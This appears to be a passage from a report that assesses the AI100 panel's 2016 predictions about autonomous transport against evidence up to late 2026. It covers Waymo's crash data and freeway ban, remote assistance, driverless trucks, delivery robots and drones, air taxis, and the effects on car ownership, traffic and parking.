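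Waymo chooses the methods and publishes the results, and it has an interest in how they look. It also has to report crashes to regulators, which gives outsiders some data to check. In California it reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard examined. This count includes any contact, however slight, so the rate is hard to compare with one for human drivers. A 2024 study co-written by employees of Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers.

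Matching the roads and conditions is also difficult, because Waymo chooses where and when to operate, while human drivers cover every street in all kinds of weather. Comparing Waymo with drivers in the same cities removes much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. Some of the reduction in injury crashes may also come from having fewer people in the cars. Nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles had no rider aboard, whereas a car driven by a person always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. This largely doesn't affect the 93 percent reduction for pedestrians, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as a full one.

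There have been too few deaths to show whether driverless taxis are less likely than human drivers to cause one. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars are at least as safe.

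There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. This evidence does not necessarily apply to other companies. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether this included miles with a supervisor.

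Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca that the public would want the cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. A tenfold improvement would mean 90 percent fewer crashes. Waymo reports a larger reduction than that in serious crashes and in crashes involving pedestrians, but a smaller one in injury crashes overall.

### Recalls, investigations and the freeway ban

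Crash rates don't capture some kinds of bad driving. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars to correct software that had let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. That December it recalled more than 3,000 because some had driven past stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had been investigating the school bus problem since October. It opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

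Freeways have caused the most serious interruption to service. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped all freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its software handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Miami Herald, and brought them back gradually from late July. Even after these changes, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

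On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended all its freeway rides, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The California ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

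Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure, so the incident would not appear in its injury statistics. But workers behind the cones depend on drivers to stay out, and most drivers do. Waymo can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers and still fail at something they find easy. The ban may also slow Waymo's growth. During the earlier pause, its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August, although the data do not prove that the pause caused the drop.

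### The people who help from outside the car

Waymo's remote assistants view the scene through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a path. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

California's data now show how often the cars need this help, which was missing from the debate over whether they are really driverless. Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in the third quarter, about one for every 200 miles. With at least 2,100 cars in the state, each needed help slightly less than once a day on average. That is far less often than every 10 or 20 minutes, a rate that even a defender of Waymo agreed would not be level 4.

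These figures also weaken Brooks's argument that remote staff cancel the savings from removing the driver. One assistant for 43 cars costs far less than 43 drivers. But the company also pays people to clean, charge and retrieve the cars, and the number of requests has grown with the miles driven. Enough staff for an ordinary day can also be too few in an emergency, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

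"Driverless" is still a fair description of a car that drives 200 miles between requests for advice, although people help run the service. The AI100 panel predicted that people would work with self-driving cars "virtually" as well as beside them, and this is one of its most accurate predictions. California has since required companies to provide some of this human support. Under new state rules, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes.

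## Trucks, delivery vehicles, aircraft and changes in city life

The AI100 panel expected self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles as well as cars. Both exist at the end of 2026. Driverless trucks run on a few long highway routes across the southern United States, and most delivery robots travel on sidewalks rather than the road.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora, led by Chris Urmson, a former technical lead of Google's self-driving project, began hauling freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Later that year it added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which Trucking Dive described as hard for a human driver to finish in a day. Aurora then had five driverless trucks. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that they had driven more than 250,000 miles by January 2026. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at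 440,000 miles on ten routes by June.

For most of that time an observer rode in the cab. The truck maker Paccar asked for one a few weeks after the launch because its vehicles contained prototype parts. According to MarketBeat, Aurora's managers told investors that the observer "does not operate" the truck and has no duty to. The trucks therefore count as driverless, but a company saves nothing on wages if it pays an observer to ride in the cab.

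Aurora planned to stop using the observer when it introduced a new fleet built on International trucks, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In July, Aurora (2026) reported that the new trucks were on the road with nobody behind the wheel, and that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks, all without an observer, by the end of the year. That would be about one in 15,000 of the roughly three million tractor-trailers in the United States. Growth could be quick after that. Roush, which fits the equipment, expected to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, and the haulier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500.

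Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its software, but its trucks have not driven far enough for this to mean much. Large trucks in the United States have about half a million police-reported crashes a year over a little more than 300 billion miles, or roughly one every 600,000 miles. At that rate, trucks with human drivers would have an almost even chance of covering 440,000 miles without a crash:

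e^(−440,000/600,000) ≈ 0.48

Their chance of avoiding a crash that was their own fault would be better still.

Paxton argues that highways are harder for software than city streets, even though the road is simple and the truck follows a known route. A truck at speed needs a long distance to stop, and one that breaks down can block several lanes. The law requires flares or similar warning devices at the roadside, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot set out, so Aurora had to find a substitute. Among Aurora's competitors, Starsky Robotics and Locomation closed, Waymo and Uber abandoned their truck projects, and Kodiak moved from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas drilling, where it had about 35 trucks in 2025.

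California issued Aurora and Kodiak its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August 2026. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Companies must begin testing with a driver aboard.

### Delivery on pavements and roads

The 2021 panel judged that delivery robots were not yet mainstream. They have multiplied since, mostly on pavements. Starship Technologies, which works mainly on American university campuses and in European towns, reported in October 2025 that it had more than 2,700 robots and had made nine million deliveries. Serve Robotics, which carries restaurant meals, reported in December 2025 that it had built a fleet of 2,000 for cities including Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta, Miami and Dallas. A pavement robot is light and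 slow, and can usually stop safely when its software cannot handle a situation, so its mistakes do much less harm than a car's.

Road delivery vehicles have done worse. Nuro, the best-funded developer, gave up building its own vehicles in 2024 and turned to licensing its software, including for robotaxis. In 2025, DoorDash introduced a small robot in the Phoenix suburbs that can use roads, cycle lanes and pavements at up to 20 miles per hour. The company also began sending some Phoenix orders in Waymo's cars, which customers have to meet at the kerb. A driverless van has nobody to carry a parcel to the door, a problem the 2016 panel did not discuss.

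In *Transportation Planning (Annotated)*, a chapter of the first AI100 report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that robots were likely to carry both "individuals and packages", and gave a Segway robot as an example. Robots now carry packages. The nearest equivalent for individuals is the self-driving wheelchair, which a few airports lend to passengers.

### Delivery drones

In August 2026 Amazon was expanding its drone delivery service to nearly 500 American cities, according to *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, 2026). The number of cities is a poor guide to how many parcels the drones carry. Walmart, which relies on outside drone operators, reported about 150,000 drone deliveries between 2021 and June 2025, or roughly 100 a day. Americans receive about 60 million parcels a day. Walmart and Wing, a sister company of Waymo, were then planning to expand from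 Dallas–Fort Worth to Atlanta, Charlotte, Houston, Orlando and Tampa. Zipline, another operator, passed two million deliveries in January 2026, but made most of them in Africa.

One obstacle is that American drone operators need special permission to fly drones beyond their own line of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule for such flights in August 2025, almost a year late. Badgi (*Beyond Line of Sight*, 2026) expects the rule to make such flights routine in deliveries, inspection and emergency response. The law requires the FAA to issue the final rule by 7 December 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to Ryan (*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

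The dispute is mainly about who gives way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions.

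### Passenger aircraft

Nobody in the United States bought a ticket for an electric vertical-takeoff air taxi in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). The FAA has not certified any such aircraft. Uber's air taxi division originally planned to start service in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their dates to 2025 and 2026. Joby and its competitor Archer now expect to carry their first American passengers in 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026).

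Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported in late November, by contrast, that Archer and a third company, Beta, had begun carrying passengers. This is almost certainly wrong about Archer. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive had said he planned to be the first passenger, in 2027, and its permit covered only piloted demonstrations from a conventional runway. *FAA Clears BETA’s ALIA eVTOL for Demonstration Flights* (Walsh, 2026) reported that Beta had received the first FAA permit of this type for an electric vertical-take-off aircraft in October. Beta may have taken people up, but without selling tickets.

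The passenger aircraft closest to service will have pilots. Companies are testing automation mainly on cargo aircraft, under a federal programme that lets them fly real missions before certification. Joby flew an automated Cessna across the country with a safety pilot who, the company said, did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another in Albuquerque with one pilot aboard and a second supervising from California. In Louisiana in late August, a hybrid-electric freighter made by Elroy Air completed the programme's first flights with nobody on board. A pilotless air taxi service in a North American city by 2030 therefore looks very unlikely.

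### Privately owned cars and vehicle design

Most automation in cars that people can buy is still driver assistance. Tesla's most advanced system can handle city streets, but the owner must supervise it. Paxton observes that Tesla can offer it fairly easily because a person is there to take liability for an accident. Mercedes-Benz went further with a system in California and Nevada that let drivers look away from the road in slow freeway traffic, though they had to take over when prompted. Mercedes left the system out of its revised S-Class in early 2026. General Motors has promised a similar system for 2028. None of these systems lets owners sleep while the car drives or send it out empty.

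Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Interacting with People (Annotated)*, thought it unlikely that vehicles which "look and function differently" would be in wide use by 2030. Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab do look different, as they have no steering wheels, but Texas has only 1,107 Cybercabs, while the United States has about 285 million motor vehicles. General Motors cancelled a similar vehicle, the Cruise Origin, in 2024. Waymo built the largest robotaxi fleet mainly by fitting sensors and computers to ordinary electric Jaguars.

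This prediction is likely to hold if "function" refers to the type of vehicle. A car with an empty driver's seat arguably functions very differently from one in 2016, so if the word also covered how a car is driven, the prediction would contradict the panel's own forecast that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace.

### Car ownership

The United States had about 269 million registered motor vehicles in 2016 and 285 million in 2023. The number grew faster than the population, and in both years between 8 and 9 percent of households had no vehicle. The predicted decline has not begun, but robotaxis are too few to have affected these national totals.

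Prices help to explain why. Obi, a price comparison company, found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43 in spring 2025. The American Automobile Association put the yearly cost of owning and running a new car at $11,577. The same money would buy:

$11,577 ÷ $20.43 ≈ 567 rides a year

The money a typical owner spends on a car each year would buy about 2,400 miles of Waymo rides, at the company's recent California average of 4.25 miles a ride. A typical American car is driven around 11,000 miles a year. Someone who drives little and pays for city parking could already save money by giving up a car, but most owners could not unless fares fell by more than three-quarters.

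Uber and Lyft provide an earlier test, because they also let people travel by car without owning one. In *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy, and transit across U.S. cities*, Ward, Michalek and colleagues (2021) compared cities before and after the services arrived and found that vehicle registrations rose by an average of 0.7 percent. This is probably in part because people bought cars to drive for the companies. Robotaxis need no drivers, so their effect on ownership could be more favourable.

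### Total driving

The panel called the effect on total driving "hard to predict", and other research supports its caution. In *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, simulated Lisbon with shared self-driving cars in place of private ones. When passengers shared rides and the metro kept running, nine out of ten cars became unnecessary and total car travel rose by 6 percent. When people rode alone and there was no metro, it rose by 89 percent. Such a simulation can show which factors matter most, but its results depend on assumptions about how willing people are to share rides.

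In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb and colleagues (2018) tried to observe people's choices directly by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to simulate owning a self-driving car. The participants could send the chauffeur on errands without them. Their cars' mileage rose by 83 percent. The sample was tiny, and the long-run increase would probably be smaller because some people probably saved up errands for the week.

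Empty miles are now a measured cost. Waymo's recent share in California, 47.9 percent, amounts to 0.92 empty miles for every mile with a passenger. The California Air Resources Board estimated that ordinary ride-hailing cars in the state were empty for 38.5 percent of their miles in 2018, or 0.63 per passenger mile. The effect of a Waymo trip on traffic therefore depends on what it replaces:

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Extra vehicle miles per passenger mile |
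|---|---|
| Driven a private car the same distance | 0.92 |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 0.29 |
| Taken an existing bus or train, or walked | 1.92 |

These figures could improve. Hubbard notes that the share of Waymo's miles with a rider aboard had risen from 45 to about 58 percent before the recent fall. But Waymo's cars currently add to traffic in all three cases. The overview's prediction that traffic jams would become obsolete looks even weaker given the record of Uber and Lyft. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, found that weekday traffic delay in San Francisco grew by 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that it would have grown by 22 percent without the two services.

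### Commuting, parking and public transport

Americans do live further from work, as the panel predicted, but for a different reason. The panel expected people to accept longer commutes because they could use the time in a self-driving car. Hardly anyone could commute by robotaxi in 2023, but many people had stopped commuting on most days. Akan, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues found in *The New Geography of Labor Markets* that the average distance between employees' homes and their employers' premises rose from 15 miles in 2019 to 26 miles in 2023. Over the same period, the share of workers who mainly worked from home rose from 5.7 to 13.8 percent, according to the Census Bureau.

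Remote work also makes it harder to measure how robotaxis affect public transport. Americans made about 9.9 billion public transport trips in 2019 and 7.7 billion in 2024, and the pandemic and remote work explain most of the drop. Ward and colleagues found that Uber and Lyft had no clear average effect on ridership. Robotaxis could still draw passengers from buses in the few cities where they are numerous, but this could not be seen in national totals.

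Parking has changed mainly through policy. San Francisco, Minneapolis, San Jose and Austin have stopped requiring developers to provide parking, largely to make housing cheaper and reduce car use. The evidence that self-driving cars could reduce the need for parking still comes from simulations. Zhang and Guhathakurta (2017), in *Parking Spaces in the Age of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated that Atlanta could free 4.5 percent of its parking land if shared self-driving cars served 5 percent of trips. Waymo's share of trips is well below 5 percent in nearly every city it serves.

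### The claims at the end of 2026

| Claim in 2016 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | Robotaxis are an ordinary sight in San Francisco but drive about 0.007 percent of US vehicle miles | True in a few places, far off as a share of driving |
| Cars will drive better than people | Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes; California has barred its cars from freeways | Well supported for Waymo on city streets, unproven for deaths and other companies |
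| Self-driving delivery vehicles and trucks will come into use | Aurora has ten truck routes; thousands of robots deliver on pavements; road delivery vehicles are rare | Correct, on a small scale |
| Flying vehicles and personal robots are likely in cities | Drones deliver parcels in many cities; no electric air taxi sells tickets | Correct if parcel drones and delivery robots count |
| Vehicles that look and work differently are unlikely to be widespread | Texas has registered 1,107 Cybercabs | Very likely to hold |
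| On-demand services will be a major force | Waymo and Tesla sell driverless rides; Uber and Lyft gave up their own self-driving units | Correct about the business, less so about the companies |
| People will work as partners to the machines | Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars | Correct |
| City-dwellers will own fewer cars | Vehicle numbers have grown faster than the population | No sign of it nationally |
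| City-dwellers will live further from work | Average distance rose from 15 to 26 miles, mainly because of remote work | Happened, but not because of automation |
| Cities will need less parking | Several cities have dropped parking requirements for other reasons | No measured effect from automation |
| The effect on total driving is hard to predict | Simulated increases for Lisbon range from 6 to 89 percent; nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty | Justified caution |
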